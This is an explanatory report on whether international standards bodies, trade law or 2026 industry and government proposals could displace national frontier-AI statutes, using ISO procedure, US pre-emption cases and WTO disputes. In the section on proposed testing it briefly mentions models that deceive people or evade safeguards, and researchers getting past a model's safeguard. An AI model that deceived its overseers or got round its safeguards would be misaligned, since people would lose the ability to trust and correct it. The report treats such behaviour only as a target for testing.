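# Can international standards bodies pre-empt national rules on frontier AI?

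## What would it mean for a standards body to pre-empt a national AI rule?

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to legislate on these models, through laws such as the European Union's AI Act and statutes in some US states, and each law sets its own threshold for which models it covers. Many technical organisations separately write standards on matters such as how to test a model or how a company should manage the risks of building one. In 2026 several proposals appeared for an international body that would write standards for frontier AI. Such a body might well require less than a country's law does, or something different, and a developer would then want to know which it has to follow.

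No standards body can by itself strike down a national AI statute. Where a standard does seem to override a statute, its force comes from something else: a treaty, another statute, a regulator that chose to accept it, or a market in which customers won't buy products that don't meet it. The question is therefore mostly about what gave the standard its force. A country that knows which of its own laws or promises did so also knows roughly what it would have to repeal or break to remove that force.

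### Standards, regulations and certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. They note that some scholars use a much wider definition that also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities.

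The ISO/IEC definition doesn't describe standards as voluntary, but trade law does. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, while compliance with a standard is not. The same testing requirements are a standard when ISO publishes them and become a technical regulation when a parliament copies them into a statute on some product. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy paper, similarly describes AI standards as mostly voluntary until policymakers reference them in regulation.

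In certification, a certifier tests or inspects something against a standard and attests that it meets the requirements. The wider term, conformity assessment, covers all such testing, inspection and certification. Accreditation is the formal check that the certifier or laboratory is competent to do this work. What a certificate shows depends on the standard behind it. For example, companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A 42001 certificate shows that a company's management system meets that standard, but not whether a particular model is safe to release.

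### How a standard gets through ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. If a national standards body wants SC 42 to write a standard on testing models before release, it follows the current procedure in ISO/IEC (2026). This is the 21st edition of the two organisations' directives and the first to apply one common set of rules to both.

1. The committee's participating members vote on the proposal, normally for 12 weeks. It needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, and four or five members (depending on the committee's size) must promise to supply experts. A "no" without a written justification doesn't count.
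2. A working group of experts writes a draft. They act as independent experts and not as national delegates, according to ISO.
3. The draft goes to the national bodies for at least eight weeks of comment, and further drafts may follow until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus here falls short of unanimity. The committee has to hear a sustained objection and try to resolve it, but the objector has no veto.
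4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on the resulting enquiry draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.
5. If the text needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it does need them, the revised text can go to a final vote of six weeks, with the same thresholds.
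6. The central office publishes the standard within six weeks.

At the normal ballot lengths, a project that passes through every stage therefore spends at least 38 weeks on votes and comments, not counting drafting. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training text for committee members, gives up to 36 months for the default path, with a shorter path for proposals that go straight to an enquiry draft. Under the directives, the central office cancels any project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Committees then typically revise a published standard every five years. That is slow for frontier AI, and a testing period set this way could easily predate the models it applies to. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should stick to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave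 the newest technical questions to more agile partners.

The voting thresholds also matter for pre-emption, because they allow a standard to pass over a country's objection. If 30 participating members and 20 other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft, at least 20 of the 30 must approve it, and up to 12 of the 50 can object without stopping it. A country whose parliament requires a long testing period could be among the 12 and see a standard with a shorter one published anyway. Its statute would be unaffected, because the voters are standards bodies, not legislatures, and no step of the procedure changes any country's law.

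### Who writes them

Roberts and Ziosi call ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, the "Big Three" of international standards. They also point out that government institutes and industry groups now publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often work much like formal standards.

| Kind of body | Examples | Who takes part | What it produces for AI |
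|---|---|---|---|
| International standards bodies | ISO and IEC; ITU | National standards bodies; governments | Voluntary international standards |
| European standards organisations | CEN and CENELEC | European countries' standards bodies | European standards, some of them in support of the EU AI Act |
| National institutes | CAISI (now CAISSI) in the US; the UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Model evaluations, guidance, contributions to standards |
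| Industry bodies | Frontier Model Forum; MLCommons | Companies and engineers | Technical reports, benchmarks |

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and works through voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the institute's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

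### Pre-emption, breach and quiet displacement

People who worry or hope that a standards body will "override" national law can have very different events in mind, and they can easily switch between them mid-argument.

In the strict legal sense, a rule is pre-empted when a higher-ranking rule displaces it, so that courts no longer apply it. The United States has the most elaborate case law on pre-emption, because its Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the cases as follows.

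- Express pre-emption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to impose labelling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones.
- Field pre-emption: federal law occupies a whole subject and leaves the states no room. In 1941 the Supreme Court set aside Pennsylvania's own registration scheme for foreigners on this ground, since Congress had already enacted a complete one.
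- Conflict pre-emption: nobody can obey both rules, or the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no avocado would be legal under both.

All of these need a lawmaker that outranks the one whose rule gives way. Congress outranks a state legislature, and the European Union outranks its member states within its powers, but ISO outranks no lawmaker. A standard can play a part in pre-emption only if a higher-ranking lawmaker gives it legal effect, and then that lawmaker, rather than the standards body, pre-empts the national or state rule.

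A country can also breach an international commitment while its domestic law stays in force. The WTO agreement, for example, encourages members to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions, as Roberts and Ziosi note, for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that ignores a relevant standard without adequate justification may face complaints from other governments. In many legal systems, though, its courts will keep enforcing the statute until the legislature changes it. The exception is a self-executing treaty, which courts apply directly, without an implementing statute. A company subject to the statute may therefore persuade another government to complain on its behalf and still lose its own case in the local court.

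A standard can also displace national rules de facto, without any law requiring it. A ministry short of technical staff might copy the standard because it already exists. Legislators might weaken a bill, or never introduce it, because the industry can point to an international text with looser requirements. Diplomacy can have the same effect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same item includes helping to ensure US dominance of international standards in the field. Neither task gives the centre any power over foreign statutes, but a government that pursues both plainly thinks standards can influence what other countries regulate.

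This effect is probably weaker for AI at present than its critics fear, at least where it depends on the market. In some industries, a few dominant buyers demand a certificate and their suppliers comply, which Roberts and Ziosi discuss as the "New Walmart Effect". AI models have customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that much power, and the experts they interviewed reported that few organisations adopt the international AI standards at all. However, interviews can't establish what happens inside ministries. When a law never passes, there is little evidence of why, and its supporters may blame a standard when the law only lacked votes.

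The distinction matters most to a legislature that wants to restore its rule. If higher law has pre-empted the rule, the legislature needs the higher lawmaker to change that law or a court to read it narrowly. If the rule breaches an international obligation, the legislature can keep it and accept the consequences abroad. If the rule was displaced only in practice, the legislature is still legally free to pass the stricter version.

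### Floors and ceilings

Even when a higher rule is binding, it does not necessarily override a stricter lower one. It may be a floor, which sets a minimum that lower authorities can exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. US hazardous-waste law is a floor because Congress included a clause preserving the states' power to impose more stringent requirements.

Ceilings can be harder to identify. In *Geier v. American Honda*, decided in 2000, the plaintiffs argued under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal safety rules let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. The Supreme Court held that the state claim was pre-empted because regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices, and a duty to fit airbags would have defeated that aim. The statute's pre-emption clause didn't cover the claim, but the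 Court found a ceiling in the purpose of the regulations. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the federal rules again offered manufacturers a choice, this time between types of rear seatbelt, but the Court let the state claim proceed because it did not regard that choice as a significant aim of the rule. On the Congressional Research Service's account, then, courts can treat two similar rules differently depending on what they think each rule was meant to achieve.

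A standard that sets a minimum amount of testing does not, on its face, conflict with a law that requires more, because anyone who satisfies the law also satisfies the standard. The standard threatens the law only if somebody with authority over the legislature declares that the minimum is also the most a country may require. For frontier AI, much of the fighting over wording will probably be about this distinction.

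### An invented test case

In a hypothetical case, a country's statute requires 60 days of independent testing before a developer releases a frontier model. An international standard specifies 30 days. A developer has completed the 30 days and holds a certificate under the standard. May it release the model on day 31?

The standard doesn't pre-empt the statute if no other law is involved, the statute doesn't mention the standard, and the country has made no relevant promise to anyone. The certificate is good evidence that the developer did 30 days of testing, but the statute requires 60. The developer also can't argue that the two requirements contradict each other, as the avocado rules do, because it can comply with both by testing for another 30 days.

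The developer could lawfully release on day 31 only if the law were different. The legislature could have provided that a certificate under the standard counts as compliance, or a higher lawmaker could have adopted the 30 days as a maximum. A treaty might help, but only if the country's courts apply it directly and give it priority over the statute. Otherwise the developer must still wait the full 60 days while the governments argue. If a regulator announced that it wouldn't pursue certificate holders, the developer could release on day 31 and very likely avoid a penalty, but the 60 days would still be the law, and the next regulator could enforce them.

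## Who wants a standards body for frontier AI, and what powers would it have?

The 30-day standard in the test case resembles a proposal made in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He called for a US standards body that would review the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By the end of September, three of the leading AI companies were planning their own body, and about 20 governments had called for work towards an international institution. Six companies had also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that does not create such a body.

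Most of these plans would leave national law untouched. Hassabis's plan would eventually produce a binding rule, and so would the federal agency that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers. But both rules would be US federal law governing what developers may release in the United States. The institution that the 20 governments have in mind could bind only states that agreed to a treaty giving it that power.

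### How the proposals came about

Much of the pressure for a standards body came from one episode in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that less capable rival models could do the same. It still had to switch off both models worldwide. It then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of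 a wake-up call".

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they promised closer coordination on advanced AI and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how it could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced US models. The scheme would govern who may use a model rather than what tests it must pass. The heads of AI companies pitched their own ideas to the leaders at the summit, and TechCentral traces Hassabis's proposal to that pitch.

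The company heads didn't all want the same kind of body. In a June essay, Amodei argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. OpenAI wrote the same month, in *built for broad benefit*, that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. In a July Financial Times article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum.

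Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices US brokers under federal oversight, and wanted it running before the end of the year. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all supported the idea within a day or so, although xAI's Elon Musk said little more than that it was a good starting point for discussion.

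Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding working-group meetings in July on a safety standards body for the AI industry, according to the Hong Kong financial news report *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (etnet, 2026). They first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies must set up a safety body even if the government didn't back it. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

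Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to set up the body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 28 September it was still a plan, and the companies were looking for a chief executive. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, an account of the same reporting in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Krishnan was a White House AI adviser until the end of June and had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning no counterpart to the agency that approves medicines.

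Two international proposals appeared on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. OpenAI's post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* urged the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the other proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, help verify compliance and convene governments once AI systems reached certain levels of capability.

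Press counts of the signatories differ. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* counts 22 leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counts 21 countries plus the European Commission, while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Singapore, the EU and 19 others. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, so 22 leaders would mean 20 countries, which matches the Straits Times count. The Call remains open to new signatories, so any count depends on when it was made. As of 22 September, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately plans to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

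UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call. On 23 September, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for both national and international standards. Neither statement created obligations for states.

Then, on 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical opinion piece from AI Central, lists its four parts: each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, empower an internal verification team, submit to an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Amodei signed the accord, although it falls far short of the agency he had asked for in June, which Congress has not created.

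### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who writes the standard? | Who tests? | What if a model fails? | Does national law give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first stage | A US standards body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and US National Labs | No legal consequence | No |
| Hassabis, second stage | The same body | The same testers | The developer may not deploy it in the US | Not abroad; Hassabis doesn't address US state laws |
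| Amodei's agency | A US federal agency | Presumably the agency, or testers it supervises | The agency can block it | Not abroad; Congress would decide for US states |
| OpenAI's technical standards | CAISI and national industry bodies, working with other countries | No new testing body | Nothing, unless a government makes the standard compulsory | No; each government decides whether to adopt |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | No powers announced | No |
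| White House accord | No common standard | Company teams and an outside auditor | No stated consequence | No |
| Call led by Finland and Norway | Governments, and perhaps a new institution later | Developers and independent evaluators | Not specified | Only if a later treaty required it |

### Who would write the tests and run them

Hassabis would give his proposed body the most technical work. It would write the test protocols and, for risks to national security, run the tests with federal agencies and the US National Labs. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk fields, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. At first the body would consult the companies when developing the tests. Later it should be able to build "held-out" tests, which developers don't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass.

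He suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter to begin with. An ISO project can take 36 months, long enough for twelve such updates. This speed is a serious advantage for frontier AI, but the requirements would change much faster than most legislatures could review them.

The body would also decide which models the rules cover. They would apply only to "Frontier-class" models, meaning those that reach certain thresholds on benchmarks the body chooses and regularly revises. If Congress wrote this definition into a statute, each revision could bring new companies under the law or release others from it without another vote. Lawyers call this dynamic incorporation by reference. Another country's parliament could copy the reference, which would make the reach of its statute depend on decisions made in the United States. A US standards body is probably more likely to change foreign law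 this way than by claiming authority over it.

Who sits on the board therefore matters a good deal. Hassabis's written proposal has a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In the Axios interview, he went further and described a board with an independent majority, alongside members from industry and government. Under both versions, industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and would have to compete with the companies for staff.

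The planned Standards Authority would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would start by turning the three companies' existing safety commitments into specific, testable criteria. Prothom Alo reports that the companies haven't decided whether it should also run tests. One argument for having it run them is that the government's own centre, CAISI, may lack the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models, which is plausible given its budget of $10 million a year.

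OpenAI's international plan nevertheless relies on CAISI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks the US to lead global standards for self-improving AI* that the plan would set standards through CAISI and national industry bodies, building on the AI safety institutes that ten countries, from Canada to Kenya, have set up. These institutes already share a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. CAISI created it in 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the post.

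The subjects OpenAI lists are narrower than those a general safety test would cover. The company is most concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. It wants common measures of progress towards this and of how much research inside a company runs without people. It also wants rules on which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and a shared scale for incident severity. Separately, OpenAI takes part in the Appia Foundation, a private effort that its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as making companies' safety practices work across organisations and jurisdictions.

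### What happens when a model fails

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, companies would share models for review voluntarily, and no law would stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly. The review could also be short. Companies would share models "up to 30 days before release", so sharing a model ten days before launch would apparently still fit the proposal. The standard in the test case is stricter because it requires a full 30 days.

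The second stage would begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust", though Hassabis doesn't say who would judge that. US law would then require a frontier model to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A Chinese company that wanted US customers would have a reason to cooperate, but one that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download may not need those customers. No authority can recall the weights after they are published.

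Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks become serious enough. He doesn't say whether a company could refuse, but without a statute behind the request, it presumably could.

Amodei's agency would not need a second stage, because a statute would give it the power from the start to block a model. Axios describes the two men as differing mainly on who holds the authority, but timing is also a large part of the difference. A voluntary body can start work within months, while an agency has to wait for Congress. The voluntary body can also improve its tests before anyone's right to sell a product depends on them. However, the stalled executive order suggests that if the voluntary version comes first, the compulsory stage may never arrive.

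Companies could give the Standards Authority some power by contract, for example by letting it publish failed tests or expel members, but they have announced no such agreement. The accord with Trump is even weaker. According to AI Central, the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as voluntary.

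Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to such schemes. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," TechCentral quotes him as saying. In trade law, a standard is voluntary by definition. But his practical point is sound, because a company under commercial pressure can ignore a failed test if failing has no consequences.

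### Which proposals would displace national law

Under the second stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer that passes the US review after 30 days may release its model in the United States. It must wait another 30 days in the test case's country, where the statute requires 60 days of independent testing. Hassabis hopes the US framework will become a starting point for shared international standards, but he doesn't ask other countries to accept the US review's results in place of their own tests.

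Suppose instead that the model fails the US review but another country's law would allow it. The developer could lawfully release it there, but may well decide that a launch without the US market isn't worthwhile. A foreign test can therefore deprive a country of a model that its law permits, though the country can still refuse any model that its law forbids. TechCentral's complaint that African governments would have no voice in the body is a reasonable one about this loss of access, but it doesn't show that the body would override safety laws.

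OpenAI is the most explicit about leaving national law in place. Its September post calls for "complementary national and international frontier standards". The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether and how to write them into its own law. The company points to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. Under this plan, the 60-day statute would clearly remain in force.

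In arguing for the standards, however, OpenAI warns that differing national rules could fragment testing and incident reporting, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. A common standard can solve this problem only if countries use it instead of their own versions, or at least add little to it. If the plan succeeded, some national rules would therefore be dropped or never written, even though no law required this.

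How much that should worry a legislature depends on the subject of the standard. A shared scale for the severity of incidents would constrain a country very little, because the country could still decide what a developer must do after a severe one. A shared testing period would constrain it more, since a country that wanted a longer period would have to justify departing from the norm. Most of the subjects OpenAI lists are like the severity scale, although the rules on human review are closer to the testing period.

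OpenAI also wants binding rules at home. Two weeks earlier, its head of global affairs had called for mandatory federal safety requirements, which he wrote industry standards should "complement—not replace", in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This is consistent with OpenAI's rejection of international licences if governments make the compulsory rules and international bodies supply only the technical methods. Until Congress acts, Lehane also supports state laws, including a California bill, SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. He hopes that the states will converge on a common baseline for Congress to adopt. Whether a federal law would then stop states from going further is a separate question, which OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation also raises.

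Neither the Standards Authority nor the accord would currently displace any law, but they could shape a later one. According to the accord, its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central argues that if that happened, the signatories would have written their own rules in advance. Congress would still have to pass the rules, and it could make them stricter or leave room for state laws.

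The Call is the only one of these proposals in which governments seek an international institution, so it has the clearest path to binding force. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted, and an AI institution with similar powers would need similar agreements. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, describes a body that would set binding standards. The English wording quoted by the Straits Times is a more cautious request for UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The Call itself does not create an agency, set capability thresholds or make testing compulsory, as Hindustan Times notes.

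If such an institution adopted a 30-day testing period, the treaty behind it would have to specify whether a country could still require 60. The Call leaves this open, but its demands are all for more testing and oversight, which suggests the period would be a minimum rather than a maximum. Membership would also matter, because the United States and China are home to the leading AI developers. Without them, the institution would have no agreement with the governments best placed to inspect those companies.

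Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are wrong to focus on a worldwide agreement. He told cash.ch's news agency that it would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. In the meantime, he said, the EU and the US government could enforce existing European legislation and the laws against computer hacking, and hold developers liable. His argument about timing is strong, though existing laws may not cover every risk that the Call's signatories have in mind. The timing argument also applies to any country considering the 60-day statute, since none of these proposals gives its parliament a legal reason to wait.

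## Can trade law make a country follow an international AI standard?

Trade law can require a government to base its product rules on an international standard. This duty already binds most countries and would apply to AI without a new treaty. But it covers only goods, and most customers use frontier models as an online service. A government can also depart from a standard that wouldn't achieve the government's aim. If it loses a trade dispute over its AI law, it can still keep the law, though other countries may retaliate against its exports.

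### What the agreement on technical barriers requires

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) binds all 166 members of the WTO. Standards get most of their legal force from Article 2.4, which requires a government that needs a technical regulation to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis" for it. The duty begins when a standard's "completion is imminent", so a draft in the last stages of the ISO process could already count.

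A government may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its legitimate objective, for example because of fundamental technological problems. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points out that no dispute has yet tested this reason. A country might invoke it by arguing that the standard's tests date from an earlier generation of models.

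Article 2.2 applies whether or not a standard exists. It says a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective goes unmet. The listed objectives include national security and human health and safety. In a dispute, the complaining government usually proposes a less restrictive alternative and has to show that it would achieve as much. To challenge a 60-day testing requirement, it would have to show that 30 days of testing would find about as many dangerous faults. That would be hard for a new model, because nobody knows its faults in advance.

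A government that follows the standard gains a legal advantage under Article 2.5. If its regulation pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with" a relevant international standard, the regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can rebut this presumption. Australia claimed the presumption for its plain packaging rules for tobacco, relying on guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The panel decided that the guidelines weren't a standard. As Azevedo explains, it also held that a regulation must match the standard more closely under Article 2.5 than under Article 2.4, and that the government claiming the presumption must prove that it meets the conditions.

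A country that copies a 30-day standard therefore gets some legal protection, while one that chooses 60 days must be ready to defend its choice. That gives a ministry a reason to copy the standard besides saving technical work.

If a draft regulation departs from the relevant standard and could significantly affect trade, the government must also notify the other WTO members early enough for them to comment. They can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, which includes all members. Azevedo estimates that members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024 and raised 51 such concerns, although she sorted the search results by hand and warns that the count may be imprecise. A concern has no legal effect on the draft, but it can make the government explain itself or change its mind before the draft becomes law.

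### Which organisations' standards count

Article 2.4 does not define "relevant international standards", an omission Dalmia criticises in *'Relevant', 'International', and 'Standards' under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement*. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names the bodies whose standards matter, but the TBT Agreement does not, so governments can take a standards project to whichever organisation suits them.

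In 2000 the TBT Committee adopted six principles for writing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Openness means the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.

In the dispute *US–Tuna II*, this principle became an obstacle for groups with restricted membership. The United States set conditions for selling tuna as "dolphin-safe". Mexico argued that the United States should have used a definition from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, which a small group of fishing nations had joined. Other countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them.

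In 2012 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels that first decide WTO disputes, held that this was not open enough. Requiring an invitation would be acceptable only if the invitation "occurred automatically" (as quoted by Azevedo) once a WTO member expressed interest. The dolphin programme's definition therefore wasn't an international standard, and the United States had no duty to use it.

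Most of the bodies proposed in 2026 would fail this test. Three companies are founding the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Hassabis's body would be American. The network of national AI safety institutes would also fail if its current members decide who may join. Article 2.4 wouldn't oblige any country to use standards from a body that fails, however good they were. The institution Finland and Norway have in mind could qualify if every WTO member had a right to join.

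ISO and IEC are in a much stronger position, because national standards bodies from any WTO member can in principle take part, though few do. Azevedo counted 40 participating and 25 observing members in their AI subcommittee in 2024, with few from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. The ruling in *US–Tuna II* concerned the right to take part, so low participation probably wouldn't disqualify a standard. If ISO and IEC took over a text written by the three companies and put it through their own ballots, critics would also find it much harder to object that it came from a closed group.

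### How closely a law must follow the standard

Much depends on the words "as a basis". The Appellate Body first considered similar language in *EC–Hormones*, a dispute under the food safety agreement. The European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade law, had banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, had voted 33 to 29 in 1995 to adopt standards that allowed five of them. The United States and Canada then relied on those standards against the Europeans.

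The food safety agreement requires governments to "base" their measures on international standards. The panel read this to mean that a measure must conform to the standard. The Appellate Body disagreed in 1998. It held that a measure can be based on a standard even if it adopts only some of its elements, and it would not lightly assume that sovereign states had accepted the stricter duty to conform. The Europeans still lost because they hadn't supported the ban with an adequate risk assessment.

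*EC–Sardines*, decided in 2002, came closer to establishing that a standard can override a law. A 1989 European regulation let sellers use the name "sardines" only for tinned *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish from European waters. Peru sold a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. *ECの鰯の表示* (Matsushita 2003), a case note for Japan's trade ministry, explains that a Codex standard reserved plain "sardines" for the European fish but let sellers call other species "X sardines", where X might be a country or a species. The name had to follow the law and custom of the country of sale and not mislead consumers.

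The Europeans objected that few countries had approved the Codex standard and that it was under review, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*. They also argued that a standard must have been adopted by consensus, but the Appellate Body rejected this, according to the UN-backed legal database InforMEA. The Europeans lost despite the standard's low take-up, which matters for AI because few organisations have adopted the existing AI standards.

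The Appellate Body then found that a regulation can't be based on a standard it contradicts. The Codex standard let Peru's exporters use the word "sardines" with a qualifier, and the European regulation forbade it.

The panel had required the Europeans to prove that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru still won, because the evidence didn't show that European consumers thought of "sardines" as only the one species, and they could have told from a qualified name what was in the tin. In 2003 the Europeans amended their regulation to let sellers use the word for other species, together with the scientific name.

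The two rulings leave a stricter AI law in an uncertain position, and much depends on the standard's wording. If the standard requires "at least 30 days" of testing, it sets only a minimum, and a 60-day law doesn't contradict it. If the standard provides that a developer may release a model after 30 days of testing, the law forbids something the standard allows, much as the European regulation did with Peru's sardines. A government that expects to want a longer period should therefore press for the words "at least" while the standard is still a draft.

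### Whether a frontier model is a product at all

The TBT Agreement covers products but not services. According to Azevedo, a rule counts as a technical regulation under WTO case law if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product and is compulsory. A rule on household robots with a model inside them could easily meet this test. But many customers use a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back without receiving the model itself. This looks much more like buying a service.

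Downloaded model weights are harder to classify. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the WTO's work programme on electronic commerce was meant to settle whether digital products are goods or services, but was still under negotiation after 25 years. Members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports, and members still disagree about which WTO rules cover digital trade.

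Governments have begun raising AI rules in the TBT Committee even though this question is unsettled. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee in 2021, and Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under a customs heading for electrical machinery. In 2022 China complained to the committee that the draft Act defined AI systems too broadly. The EU replied that it had taken account of the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. According to Business and Maritime West Africa, the committee held a session in 2025 on emerging technologies, including AI.

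These notifications are good evidence that governments want to discuss AI rules as trade barriers, but they don't establish that the TBT Agreement covers AI services. A cautious government might notify a law just to avoid a complaint that it had failed to do so. Azevedo argues that a measure's legal status still needs examining after notification.

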